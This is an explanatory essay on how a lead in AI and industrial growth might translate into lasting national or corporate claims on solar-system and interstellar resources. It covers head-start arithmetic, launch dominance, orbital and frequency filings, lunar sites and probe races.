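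A country can turn a temporary lead into a lasting claim only if the lead lasts until most of the claiming happens, which may be quite late. If the total amount claimed doubles every year until the pool runs out, half of the pool is claimed in the last year and three-quarters in the last two. Suppose the leading country makes 90% of all claims until its lead disappears, and 25% after that. It would end up with about 58% of the pool if its lead disappeared one year before the pool ran out, and about 41% if it disappeared two years before.

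| When the lead disappears | Country's share of the pool |
|---|---|
| When the pool runs out | 90% |
| One doubling earlier | 58% |
| Two doublings earlier | 41% |
| Three doublings earlier | 33% |

A country whose lead in AI ends before large-scale claiming begins might turn very little of that lead into lasting claims. These figures would be higher if the country's early claims gave it energy and materials for making later ones.

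Davidson leaves open whether a country could also get more than its current share, for example by turning 60% of world output into more than 90% of the solar system. In terms of the contest formula, he does not commit to a value of *r*. Other countries would have good reason to resist such a grab, as we saw earlier. But he notes that the leader might weaken their resistance by credibly promising to respect their sovereignty on Earth. They might then think distant asteroids were not worth a war.

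A large share of resources might not let a country dominate others. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace made this point to Davidson in an exchange below Forethought's essay. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't impose its will on either, because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson replied that a country with such a large economic lead would probably also get a technological lead, which might eventually let it disable its rivals' weapons. Until then, nuclear weapons protect what a country already has, but it's less clear that a country would risk nuclear war to stop a rival from claiming resources that nobody owns.

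### Could one company do it?

Companies are usually better coordinated than countries, so a company might find it easier to avoid sales that help its rivals. Davidson thinks it is unlikely but surprisingly plausible that one company could outgrow the rest of the world.

In Davidson's scenario, a company first gets a monopoly on the most advanced AI. It might be the first to automate AI research, then use its lead to buy most of the world's AI chips, lobby for favourable rules, or sabotage competitors. By then AI would do far more thinking than humans, so the company would control nearly all of the world's cognitive labour. But it would still need factories, machines and robots. World output is about $100 trillion a year, and Davidson assumes the physical capital behind it is worth four times as much, or $400 trillion, which is more than any company could buy.

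The company would instead have to build physical capital before its monopoly ended. Davidson generously supposes that it acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months left. If the capital doubles every month, it grows to $512 trillion, which is more than everyone else has. If it doubles once a year, it grows to only $1.7 trillion.

Davidson originally thought monthly doubling was unlikely, because he expected physical capital to take about a year to double just after AGI. A commenter replied that AI might improve a great deal between AGI and the end of the monopoly, and that if the growth rate doubled with every three doublings of capital, an initial doubling time of 2.4 months, rather than one, would be enough for the scenario. Davidson then added a note to the essay saying he now found the scenario more plausible.

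He still bet against it in the comments on Forethought's essay, where he described a more realistic case with a six-month lead and about $250 billion of physical capital. Monthly doubling would turn that into only $16 trillion. To pass $400 trillion in six months, the capital would have to double about every 17 days on average.

The company has to overtake everyone else before they get similar AI, because producers improve as they produce more, which economists call learning by doing. If the rest of the world still has more capital when it gets similar AI, it will build more machines in the next doubling, learn more from building them, and grow faster from then on. The one exception Davidson noted is that a company with much more intelligent AI might learn more from each machine.

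Existing companies could also demand a large share of the gains. ASML could refuse the leader's terms, wait six months and deal with the leader's closest competitor. The *AI 2027* forecaster thought the leader would get round this by buying ASML, poaching its staff or paying its suppliers to work for the leader instead. Davidson expected this to take months that the leader could hardly spare.

The two also disagreed about whether other people could use their money to claim resources in space. Davidson thought anyone with enough money could buy AI and spacecraft. The forecaster replied that a company that wanted those resources for itself wouldn't sell anyone the means to reach them. If so, the rest of the world could get rich from trade with the company and still end up with almost none of the unclaimed resources.

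### How long a head start has to be

Even a small actor can overtake everyone else if it starts growing early enough. Suppose each claim helps its owner make more claims, as when solar collectors power a factory that builds more collectors, so that an actor's claims double in each period of length *D*. One actor has 1 unit of capacity and everyone else together has 99. The small actor starts growing a time *T* before the others, who do not grow until then.

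When the others begin, the small actor's capacity has doubled *T*/*D* times, so it has 2^(*T*/*D*) units. Both sides then grow at the same rate, so the ratio between them stays constant. The small actor matches the others' 99 units if 2^(*T*/*D*) = 99, which requires a head start *T* of about 6.6 *D*. To hold 90% of the total, it needs nine times as much as the others, or 891 units, which requires a head start of about 9.8 *D*.

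More generally, an actor that starts with a share *a* and wants a share *s* needs a head start of

*T* = *D* × log2[*s*(1 − *a*) / (*a*(1 − *s*))].

| Initial share | Doublings to reach 50% | Doublings to reach 90% | Lead for 90%, yearly doubling | Lead for 90%, monthly doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.6 | 9.8 | 9.8 years | 9.8 months |
| 10% | 3.2 | 6.3 | 6.3 years | 6.3 months |
| 25% | 1.6 | 4.8 | 4.8 years | 4.8 months |
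| 60% | already there | 2.6 | 2.6 years | 2.6 months |

Starting small is less of a handicap than it seems, because an actor with only 0.1% needs about 10 doublings to equal everyone else combined, just over three more than an actor with 1%. But with yearly doubling, even the 1% actor needs nearly seven years in which nobody responds. With monthly doubling, it needs less than seven months, about as long as the lead in Davidson's company case.

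The most important assumption is that rivals' capacity stands still during the head start. If the other 99% instead spend that time doubling their industry on Earth at the same rate, they still have 99 times the small actor's capacity when they begin claiming. If each side claims resources at a rate proportional to its capacity, and the pool lasts for one more doubling, the small actor ends with about 2% of it, even after a head start of 9.8 doublings. If the pool ran out after a tenth of a doubling, the small actor would get about 13%.

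The formula therefore fits best when rivals must make claims of their own to grow, perhaps because they have run out of room on Earth, and fits badly when they are only busy with something else.

The formula also assumes that both sides have the same doubling time once they have started. Latecomers who copy mature machines might grow faster. If the leader is three doublings ahead and doubles every 12 months, rivals that double every nine months need nine years to catch up. If the unclaimed resources run out before then, the leader keeps whatever remains of its lead. The formula also assumes that nobody stops the leader or takes its claims away, and that there is enough left to claim for growth to continue.

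### How fast an automated economy could double

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives one of the most detailed estimates of doubling times. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, used US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. For example, steelmaking needs ore and electricity, and machinery needs steel. With these tables and data on how much equipment each industry uses and how fast it wears out, we can calculate the fastest rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself. Binder finds that a fully automated economy using the production methods of 2017 could double about once a year.

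Today's economy grows much more slowly because it consumes about four-fifths of what it produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. An economy with robots to staff new factories could reinvest far more.

Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), adds the cost of robots and computers, higher mining and fuel costs, and construction delays. If everything is reinvested, the economy then doubles in nine months to 1.2 years, depending on how continuously factories run. With a plausible amount of consumption, doubling takes 1.2 to 2.2 years. Across these estimates, an actor with 1% of the economy would need a head start of 5 to 15 years to equal everyone else combined.

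*Taking AGI literally bananas* (2026) gets a similar rate from a standard growth model. If there were 100 million AIs that could each do a person's work, and their number doubled every year, output would soon roughly double every year too.

The first doubling would be slower, because today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machines. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses energy production as a measure of the economy's size. If half of output goes to investment and new capital takes six months to become productive, energy production takes 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 years to double again. At the beginning, a two-year lead therefore amounts to less than half a doubling. Binder's claim that a two-year head start means four times the production is true only once the economy is doubling every year.

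Countries could also pull ahead by consuming less. *The AI Industrial Explosion* compares two equal countries that could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year if they reinvested everything. If one does so and the other reinvests half, the first produces about twice as much after two years, and would produce about seven times as much after five years if both continued. A country whose population or government was willing to delay consumption could gain this kind of lead without a head start or secrets.

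Many economists don't expect growth this fast. Jones and Tonetti model an economy in which some tasks are "weak links" that hold back everything else. Even when machines do most tasks and are improving rapidly, output depends on the tasks that people still do. They find that faster automation raises output by only 4% by 2040 and 19% by 2060, compared with a world in which growth doesn't accelerate. Their results are preliminary, and they used ChatGPT to estimate how quickly tasks become automated. If they are right, a few years' head start is worth only a small fraction of a doubling in output.

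Binder replies that workers would move to whatever tasks remained. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. The disagreement is largely about how complete automation will be. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically, because machines could then build more machines. Automating research would speed up this growth, but might not be enough to produce it alone. A country that led in AI but lacked robots might therefore gain less than Davidson's first argument implies.

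Particular industries could also cause delays. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one critic suspected that makers of advanced chips could not double production every year, however much money they had. Binder answered that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, but conceded that a bottleneck inside a larger industry might not show up in the tables. Another critic asked who would buy all the extra goods. Others replied that states in an arms race could want almost unlimited amounts of equipment, even if people might not want twice as many cars every year.

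Binder's figures are best read as estimates of how fast an automated economy could grow if its owners wanted it to. One reader made this point when reposting Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), remarking that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives little indication of how likely it is. Binder also holds technology constant, so his method can't show whether doubling times would later fall to months or weeks. Davidson thinks they could eventually fall to weeks, and his company case depends on this happening within a few months of the company getting its monopoly.

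### Whether Earth settles the matter before space

Jordan Stone, who writes about space governance, divides the competition for the long-term future into three stages. In the first, someone might dominate Earth through advanced AI or self-replicating machines. If nobody does, someone might dominate the solar system by building a Dyson swarm. If that doesn't happen, competition moves to the rest of the galaxy. Stone guesses there is about a 70% chance that the first stage decides the outcome, about a 30% chance that the second does, and almost no chance that the third does.

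The second stage gets so much weight because a swarm could power its own expansion. In Stone's model, collectors grow about 80-fold in the first four years of self-powered expansion. If the first mover spent $500 million to begin this process, a rival that started four years later would have to spend $40 billion to catch up. By the head-start formula, an 80-fold gain would raise an actor's share from 1% to about 45% of the total if no one else grew.

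One critic argued that anyone with the technology to build self-replicating industry in space could also build it on Earth, and would be racing to do so. The critic expected no capable country to allow a one-year gap, because it would be decisive. Stone answered that countries might choose to build in different places. A weaker country could move into space while stronger ones were still competing on Earth, and eventually overtake them because space has so much more energy to collect.

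Davidson doubted that the second stage would add much. He thought Earth had enough room for growth for a leader to become dominant without going to space. The arithmetic supports this if growth accelerates with size and rivals can't copy the leader. In the example with starting outputs of 60 and 40, the leader has 98% of total output by the time the total has grown about 60-fold. Humanity's energy use could grow 10,000-fold before it matched the sunlight reaching Earth.

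But if growth is fast and steady, or if rivals copy quickly, shares on Earth may never become so unequal. Stone's second stage then matters much more, since claims in space could lock in whatever shares countries have at the time. A country that expects to lose its lead also has the most to gain from claiming early, even at a high cost, because it would later have a smaller share of the world's industry with which to make claims.

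## Occupying orbits, lunar sites and launch capacity

The Outer Space Treaty bans national ownership, but a country or company can still keep others out of a place in space by controlling the only cheap way to get there, registering the radio frequencies first, or filling the best spot with equipment that others have to avoid. Such an advantage affects who ends up with the solar system only if it is large, lasts until large-scale claiming begins, and helps its holder make claims elsewhere.

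### Control of launch

Nearly everything people use in space has to leave Earth on a rocket, and SpaceX carries out more than half of the world's launches. According to Black Enterprise's *SpaceX’s Market Share In The Commercial Space Launch Industry* (2026), SpaceX launched 171 times in 2025, Rocket Lab 20 times and Europe's Arianespace seven times. The world's rockets carried about 3,020 tons of payload that year, of which 85% was American.

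In Forethought's podcast episode on launch dominance, Avi Parrack, who worked there on space and AI, and Tom Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of world launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. Going from 85% to 99% would take the United States from launching about six times as much as everyone else combined to launching 99 times as much.

A Starship can carry about 150 tons. If other countries kept launching about 450 tons a year, the United States would reach 99% with roughly 300 Starship flights a year. This is only a rough guide, because American rockets also carry foreign satellites. SpaceX is still far from that rate. *Starship's triumph and Vulcan's failure* (Dreier, 2026) describes how Starship's upper stage first returned from orbit to its launch tower on 14 November 2026. Before that flight, a reader of an earlier Forethought interview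 with Parrack put the chance of daily Starship launches by 2032, or of costs as low as $100 per kilogram, at less than 5%. That estimate may now look pessimistic, but one successful return is weak evidence that Starship will reach 300 flights a year.

The American share would in effect be SpaceX's share, and SpaceX can exclude others by keeping its rockets for itself. Elon Musk plans to retire the company's older Falcon rockets once Starship flies reliably. According to Dreier, SpaceX has reportedly stopped booking new commercial launches on them, and Starship can so far release only Starlink satellites. Customers have few other options. The day after Starship's return, a Vulcan rocket carrying 40 of Amazon's satellites failed. An explosion damaged the launch pad of Blue Origin's New Glenn, and Rocket Lab has delayed its larger rocket until 2027.

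Tim Farrar, a satellite consultant, doubts that SpaceX would face effective competition in satellite communications or orbital computing if it dominated launch. Asianet Newsable's *ASTS, RKLB, LUNR, RDW Stocks Slide Overnight* gives the example of AST SpaceMobile, which competes with SpaceX's Starlink and relies on SpaceX to launch its satellites.

It is less clear how long the lead would last. The payload launched worldwide more than quintupled between 2020 and 2025, doubling about every two years. A rival with 1/99 of US launch capacity would need 6.6 doublings to match it, which would take about 14 years at the recent rate even if US capacity stopped growing. Advanced AI could shorten this by speeding up rocket design and manufacturing, but it could also help the leader expand.

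### From launch to industry

Parrack and Davidson discuss four advantages for whoever industrialises the solar system first: scarce orbital slots, more chances to iterate, space robotics, and material that does not have to be launched from Earth.

Companies that launch more often get more practice. At its 2025 rate, SpaceX makes as many flights in about two weeks as Arianespace makes in a year. A company that can afford to lose equipment can also test mining machines and robots in space, while its rivals can't afford to waste attempts. But much of what the leader learns may eventually spread, because rivals can see which designs succeed and avoid the ones that fail, as they can with AI and factories on Earth.

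The advantage with the most potential to grow comes from using material already in space. A kilogram needs about 2.8 megajoules to escape the Moon's gravity, compared with about 32 megajoules to reach low orbit from Earth's surface. More importantly, a factory that builds more factories from lunar or asteroid material does not depend on rockets for most of its growth.

Suppose a country lands a 100-ton factory that doubles in mass every year. After ten years it has about 100,000 tons of industry. A rival that sends up 1,000 tons of finished equipment every year has only 10,000 tons by then. If the rival instead lands its own 100-ton factory three years after the leader, it stays three doublings behind and has about 11% of their combined industry.

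In this example, when a country lands its first factory matters far more than how many tons it launches in total. A country that can launch only 450 tons a year could still deliver a 100-ton factory within months. If the smallest workable factory weighed 45,000 tons, the leader could deliver it in a year, while the smaller country would need a century at its present capacity. Nobody knows how heavy the first self-expanding factory would have to be, so a 99% share of launch capacity could matter enormously or hardly at all.

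A weaker country might overtake stronger ones by moving into space first. JordanStone thinks this could work if the country already had mining and manufacturing there and could therefore expand quickly.

### Pulling up the ladder

A leader that wanted more than a head start could try to stop others from following. Stone and colleagues describe two ways to do this. Soft lock-out means taking scarce orbits, frequencies and lunar sites so that rivals have to pay more to enter the space industry. Hard lock-out means using force to stop their rockets.

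They estimate that soft lock-out would add $49–73 billion, or roughly 5–7%, to the cost of a space industry that would otherwise cost about $1 trillion. By itself, this would barely change anyone's share. Under the contest formula, if two countries spend the same amount but one gets 7% less for each dollar, the other gets about 52% of the prize when *r* is 1 and about 54% when *r* is 2. The extra cost is also small compared with fast growth, since an economy that doubles every year grows by 7% in about five weeks.

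Hard lock-out would matter much more. Stone and colleagues consider orbital interceptors that destroy rockets as they launch. They estimate that such a system would cost $150–390 billion to set up, or $0.6–1.6 trillion over 20 years, if rivals launch only from today's fixed sites. The United States could afford this. It is already planning Golden Dome, a missile-defence system with similar capabilities and an estimated cost of $1.2 trillion over 20 years.

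FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) compares Golden Dome's space-based interceptors to Brilliant Pebbles, an American plan from the 1980s. The debate over Brilliant Pebbles was largely about how many satellites it would need and whether anyone could launch them all. Cheap launch makes the number of satellites less of an obstacle, so dominance in launch could help a country deploy enough interceptors to deny launch to others.

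Rivals could respond by jamming, hacking or attacking the system, launching too many rockets for it to stop, or threatening war on Earth. The leader would also have to keep the blockade working until its space industry had outgrown the rest of the world. If that took ten years, a blockade that failed in year three might leave a rival three doublings behind instead of ten. Stone and colleagues' 5% chance of a decisive advantage refers to the case in which hard lock-out succeeds.

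Parrack expects, with good reason, that the United States will build the capability to block other countries' launches but hold back from using it. Destroying another country's rockets would risk war, and a system that could stop every launch might also stop nuclear missiles. Nuclear rivals would then have a reason to act before the system was finished, even if they didn't care about asteroids. However, the United States could gain from the capability without using it. Parrack and Davidson discuss how launch dominance could shape a grand bargain between the United States and China even if no space race happens. Such a bargain might give the leading country a larger share than it started with, though probably a much smaller one than a successful blockade would.

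Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse, examines whether a first mover could establish a self-sustaining presence beyond Earth and then use debris to make it too dangerous for anyone else to follow. Moorhouse thinks this is unlikely to work, because a rocket leaving Earth passes through the debris in minutes, while a satellite spends years in it. Moorhouse estimates that debris at present levels would destroy about one such rocket in two million. Even a severe chain reaction of accidental collisions would probably make some orbits unusable without preventing rockets from leaving Earth.

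A deliberate attempt would be more dangerous, but it would be hard to hide, and other countries could respond before it succeeded. They could add shielding to their rockets, launch their own spacecraft while they still could, or unite against the country responsible. Moorhouse also points out that a country strong enough to defeat this resistance could probably dominate the world directly, so it would have little need to use debris. Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?* recommends more thorough payload inspections. In later comments, Moorhouse described debris as much less important to the long-term future than it had first seemed, but allowed that there might be better ways to block launches.

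### Registering orbits and frequencies

Countries can also gain priority in space by filing plans for satellite networks with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. The filings help prevent interference between satellites that use the same radio frequencies. Each one describes the network's orbits, frequencies, transmissions and service area. After the ITU publishes a filing, other operators can identify conflicts and negotiate. They might agree to change frequencies, reduce power or point their beams elsewhere before the network goes on the register.

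Filing early gives an operator priority over those who file later. Forrester (2026) explains in *China files for 244,000 satellites with ITU* that latecomers have to "get in line" and coordinate with the earlier applicant, even if that applicant hasn't launched anything. Filing is therefore a form of first possession, but it gives the applicant protection from interference rather than ownership of the orbit. Later operators can still use the same region if they can avoid causing interference.

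Deadlines are supposed to prevent hoarding. An operator must have at least one satellite working within seven years of filing, 10% of the network within nine, half within 12 and all of it within 14. But Green Matters' *China Wants to Launch 200,000 Satellites* quotes Farrar as saying there is "very little penalty" for filing in this way.

In December 2025, China filed for two networks, CTC-1 and CTC-2, each with 96,714 satellites in 3,660 orbital planes (Maruccia, *China seeks approval to launch massive orbital satellite constellation*). China had already requested coordination with other operators for CTC-1, while CTC-2 was still at the advance publication stage. By June 2026, Forrester put China's filings at 244,000 satellites, compared with 1,300 to 1,900 Chinese-made satellites in orbit. Qianfan, one of China's rivals to Starlink, had only 201 satellites in orbit that month (Ling, 2026,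 *Starlink rival Qianfan hits satellite milestone*).

The early deadlines are easier to meet than the final one. China launched 92 rockets in 2025. If it kept up that rate and used every launch for the two CTC networks, each rocket would have to carry about 23 satellites to deploy 10% of them in nine years. Completing both networks in 14 years would require about 150 satellites per rocket. China could therefore keep its place in line for years without coming close to finishing, and might build a much larger rocket fleet in the meantime.

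A filing is worth little if nobody believes the satellites will be launched. Rwanda filed for 327,000 satellites in 2021, and other operators carried on much as before. Priority is most valuable to a country that can also launch satellites, so filings tend to reinforce an advantage in rockets.

Fast economic growth would make the deadlines much less effective. Seven years is a fairly short time to build a satellite network today, but in an economy that doubled every year, industry would grow 128-fold in that time. An early applicant could hold its place through most of that growth without any satellites. This could make its advantage last, though the ITU's members could shorten the deadlines if they saw this coming.

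### Data centres in orbit

SpaceX's plan for up to a million data-centre satellites is the largest American claim. The company applied in January 2026 to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites. The FCC approved the network, now called Starmind, on 25 November. The Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026) lists the American Astronomical Society, Viasat and Amazon's satellite company among the objectors. Their concerns included collisions and failures to dispose of old satellites.

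Under the approval, SpaceX loses the licence if it has no working satellite by 25 November 2033 (Szondy, 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*). It must finish the network by November 2040 (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*). Meeting the 2040 deadline would mean deploying almost 200 satellites a day, starting now. SpaceX expects to deploy the first ones as early as 2028 (CBS News, *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites*).

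A regulator can also restrict a claimant. In January 2026, the FCC allowed SpaceX a total of 15,000 second-generation Starlink satellites and deferred its request for more. Outlook Business' *FCC Clears 7,500 more Starlink Gen2 Satellites* adds that SpaceX must have half of them working by December 2028 and the rest by December 2031.

The most attractive orbits for data centres follow the line between day and night. Satellites there are in sunlight almost all the time, and a solar panel produces three to five times as much energy as it would at a good site on the ground. This is the main economic argument for orbital data centres in Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (lead author Parrack).

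Solar power in orbit isn't economical at today's launch price of about $1,500 per kilogram. At $250, it would cost about as much as power from an off-grid site on Earth that runs continuously. At $50, it would be cheaper than any current source on the ground.

Cooling is less of an obstacle to data centres in orbit than critics often assume. Forethought estimates that the equipment for radiating away their heat would make up only 2–5% of the total cost. Repairs are a bigger problem. If 9% of chips fail every year and nobody can replace them, about 38% will have failed after five years, and the panels and radiators that served them will have lost much of their value. Slow links between satellites would also make it hard to train large models in orbit, so the first data centres there would probably only run models trained on Earth.

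Forethought concludes that orbital data centres probably won't provide a meaningful share of computing before 2030, but could account for much or even most of the computing capacity added during the 2030s. This forecast assumes that AI doesn't transform the economy first. If it did, the rush to grow might favour oil and gas on Earth for a time and delay the move to space.

SpaceX would have an advantage over other owners of orbital data centres because it sets the price of launch. If it could launch for $100 per kilogram and charged its competitors $250, its own orbital power would be cheaper than off-grid power on the ground, while theirs would cost the same as ground power. Google, Blue Origin and several start-ups also plan orbital data centres, and a Chinese network has already run an AI model on 12 satellites, but only SpaceX's Starship is currently on track to make launch cheap enough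 for large networks.

Physically occupying the orbits could also keep others out, since satellites need room to avoid each other. SpaceX already operates about two-thirds of all active satellites, but it would have to keep replacing them to hold its orbits. If each Starmind satellite lasted five years, maintaining a million would take 200,000 new ones a year. An operator that lost access to cheap launch would gradually lose its orbits.

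Possession would also depend on other countries' restraint. Moorhouse notes that an orbital data centre is hard to reinforce or repair, and that destroying one would kill nobody. The data centre would remain subject to national law, so the US government could fine SpaceX or prosecute its managers. Neither weakness matters much in peacetime, but they make such satellites a poor means of keeping anything that rivals badly want.

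Even Starmind would use only a tiny share of the solar system's resources. SpaceX described it to the FCC as a first step towards a civilisation that can harness the Sun's full power. Each satellite is 70–75 metres long. Even on the generous assumption that each carried a 75-metre square of solar panels, a million of them would catch under eight terawatts of sunlight. That is a little less than half of humanity's energy use and one part in 50 trillion of the Sun's output. The network would have to double about 45 times to catch the rest. Starmind could still help SpaceX claim more later, by earning income and because SpaceX would have the rockets and factories needed to build it.

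### The peaks of near-constant sunlight

On most of the Moon, night lasts two weeks, which is a serious problem for anything that runs on solar power. But the Moon's axis is almost upright, so the Sun circles close to the horizon at the poles. A few high ridges there, called the peaks of eternal light, get sunlight nearly all the time. Their combined area is about one square kilometre, out of the Moon's 38 million. The floors of nearby craters never get sunlight and may contain ice.

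In a 2016 thought experiment, Martin Elvis, Tony Milligan and Alanna Krolikowski imagined that someone put a telescope on one of the peaks to study the Sun. The instrument could be little more than a long antenna wire, so it would be fairly easy to install with existing technology. Other visitors might disturb its measurements, so its owner could reasonably ask them to stay away. The owner would then have something close to possession of the peak without claiming the ground.

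The Outer Space Treaty leaves room for this because a country keeps control of the equipment it places on the Moon, and other countries must avoid harmful interference with it. The Artemis Accords, a set of principles led by the United States, go further and provide for safety zones around lunar operations. Gilbert's *Safety Zones for Lunar Activities under the Artemis Accords* reviews the history of these zones and the obligations they involve. A zone with a one-kilometre radius would cover just over three square kilometres, about three times the area of all the peaks together. The peaks are scattered, so one zone would not cover them all, but a few well-placed zones could cover the best ones.

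Open Lunar Foundation's *Regulation Without Appropriation* warns that a first operator's temporary zone could become permanent territory after five or fifty years. A zone is easier to justify as a safety measure if it has an end date and protects others from a particular hazard, such as dust from landings. A telescope could need protection for as long as it works, and its owner could keep extending that protection by replacing the telescope.

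The United States and China both want to build near the Moon's south pole. A US presidential order of December 2025 set goals of returning astronauts to the Moon by 2028 and placing the first parts of an outpost there by 2030. China aims to land astronauts by 2030 and to build a research station near the pole with Russia during the following decade. An uncrewed lander could install the telescope, so either country could occupy a peak well before it had a base.

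Countries are already preparing to share the Moon's radio spectrum. On 26 November 2026, the ITU adopted its first resolution on frequencies for lunar exploration, which China had proposed with Russia and Brazil. According to the Chinese news report *我国主导推动ITU通过月球探索决议 频谱治理开启新篇章* (2026), ten countries had filed for lunar satellite networks by then. The resolution gives no country exclusive use of any band, and engineers still have to study how the networks can avoid interfering with each other.

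An early claim to a peak could last a long time, because it costs little to maintain and nobody can make another peak. But the peak would provide very little energy. A square kilometre of panels facing the Sun would catch about 1.4 gigawatts of sunlight, roughly a ten-millionth of what falls on the whole Moon. Latecomers could raise panels on tall masts, bring nuclear reactors, or lay power cables from several sites in sunlight at different times. These alternatives would cost more. Stone and colleagues include the best lunar sites in their estimate that soft lock-out would raise a follower's costs by 5–7%.

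The peaks would matter most if they let one country build a self-expanding industry years before anyone else. JordanStone argues that early control of places such as the lunar poles, along with fuel depots and launch capacity, could give a small group a large advantage once AI made rapid expansion possible. This would require the industry to exist before the AI. The concern is therefore greater if an intelligence explosion comes closer to 2060 than to 2030, because countries would have decades to expand from a few instruments on a ridge to mines and factories.

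## Claims on other stars: launching early, being overtaken, holding on

Almost all reachable resources are around other stars. Whoever first launches probes towards those stars keeps them only if nobody overtakes the probes or seizes the stars afterwards.

### What it would take to reach every galaxy

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how humanity could send probes to every reachable galaxy. They wanted to show how puzzling it is that we see no aliens, but their plan also gives an estimate of the resources needed to enter the race.

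The plan begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Machines use the power to mine the planet and throw material into orbit, where it becomes more solar collectors, which power more mining and eventually form a Dyson swarm. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight becomes useful power, that a tenth of that power goes into lifting material, that half of the planet is usable, and that turning rock into working collectors takes five years. On these assumptions, the machines take apart Mercury in 31 years, most of it in the last four.

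Each probe carries a replicator, a machine that lands on an asteroid and builds copies of itself from the material there. A small acorn weighs about a gram and can grow into an oak, so Armstrong and Sandberg think 30 grams would be enough for a replicator. A much more cautious design from 1980 weighed 500 tons.

Launchers that stay in the solar system, such as electromagnetic guns, would accelerate the probes. But each probe has to carry the fuel it needs to stop, which makes up nearly all of its mass.

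| How the probe stops | Speed (share of light speed) | Launch mass | Galaxies within reach | Probes per galaxy | Time to power all launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 50% | 35 tons | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
| Fusion rocket | 80% | 15 tons | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter rocket | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours |
| No rocket; the expansion of the universe slows it | 99% | 1 kg | 4.1 billion | 40 | 24 minutes |

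Each fusion probe needs about as much energy as humanity now uses in 20 months. The swarm could launch all 1.5 billion of them in six hours. One successful landing per galaxy is enough, because the replicator would build a new swarm and send slower probes to the galaxy's other stars.

Even a small actor could take part, since someone who owned 1% of the swarm could launch the entire fusion fleet in 25 days. Armstrong and Sandberg expect some groups to want to leave, and suggest that a dominant group might send probes everywhere first just to stop them.

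The launches need little energy only if the replicator is tiny. If it weighed 500 tons, the launches would take the whole swarm between 750 and 11,400 years, depending on the type of rocket. Someone who owned 1% of the swarm would need at least 75,000 years, so a small actor could aim for only a small fraction of the galaxies.

Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the weakest. At 99% of light speed, hitting a speck of dust can destroy a probe. They calculate that about 31 probes must set out for one to reach the most distant galaxies, and they round this up to 40. With ten times as much dangerous dust, their formula gives about 700 trillion probes per galaxy. If the fission rocket were half as efficient, the 35-ton probe would have to weigh more than 9,000 tons. On the other hand, the plan doesn't use magnetic sails, which might slow a probe without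 fuel.

Dust is also much denser inside our galaxy than between galaxies. In an interview with MIRI, an AI risk research institute, Sandberg said that a fast spacecraft flying through the plane of the Milky Way would probably hit a grain, at least in some directions. The 2013 plan might therefore need staging points thousands of light-years outside the galaxy. That adds little to a journey of billions of years, but someone would have to reach the staging points before launching from them.

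### Why leaving later can mean arriving first

A probe's technology is fixed at launch, while technology at home keeps improving. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, called this an incentive trap, because people may delay leaving as long as they expect a faster ship to overtake them. Kennedy's "wait calculation" finds the best time to leave. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes the result for a star six light-years away, about the distance of Barnard's Star. If growth continues at 1.4% a year, travellers should leave in about 635 years, and their journey will take 145 years.

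These numbers fit a simple model in which the energy available for travel grows by 1.4% a year. Kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed, so speed grows by about 0.7% a year. We can use this model to compare other departure dates.

| Departure (years from now) | Length of journey | Arrival (years from now) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12,000 years | 12,000 |
| 300 | 1,490 years | 1,790 |
| 500 | 370 years | 870 |
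| 635 | 145 years | 780 |
| 800 | 46 years | 846 |

Travellers who left 300 years from now would arrive to find that others had been living there for a thousand years. Those who waited 800 years would also arrive too late, but only by 66 years.

Waiting another year makes sense if it shortens the journey by more than a year. When speed grows by 0.7% a year, this is true of any journey longer than about 143 years. Kennedy (2013), in *The Wait Calculation*, points out that a ship leaving at the best time arrives before ships that leave at any other time. Since only the first arrivals can be sure of a return on their investment, Kennedy expected the calculation to push societies back into competing groups.

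Faster progress makes leaving early an even bigger mistake. If speeds doubled every year, waiting would make sense for any journey longer than 17 months. Light takes over four years to reach the nearest star, so nobody would have reason to leave until speeds were close to that of light and could no longer double.

Kennedy thought it irrational to delay a launch in the hope of a breakthrough. In a passage quoted by Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar flight, he argued that overall growth comes from many sectors, so a discovery in one is unlikely to change the overall rate suddenly. But advanced AI could speed up research in most sectors at once. Anyone who expects this soon has a good reason to hold back their probes until it happens.

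### When the richer side takes everything

*Space races* (Sandberg 2018) considers two groups that set out from the same place with fully developed technology. If each can see what the other is doing, the richer group gets everything. It sends the same probes to the same places as its rival and spends its extra resources on making them faster.

Suppose one group has 60 units of resources and the other has 40. Each builds 20 units' worth of probes and uses the rest as energy to launch them. If matter converts perfectly into energy, as Sandberg assumes, the richer group's probes travel at 94% of light speed and the poorer group's at 87%. The richer group arrives 19 years earlier at a star 200 light-years away and, ignoring the expansion of the universe, 94 million years earlier at one a billion light-years away. The group with 60% of the resources thus takes the whole pool, as if the exponent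 *r* in Tullock's contest formula were infinite.

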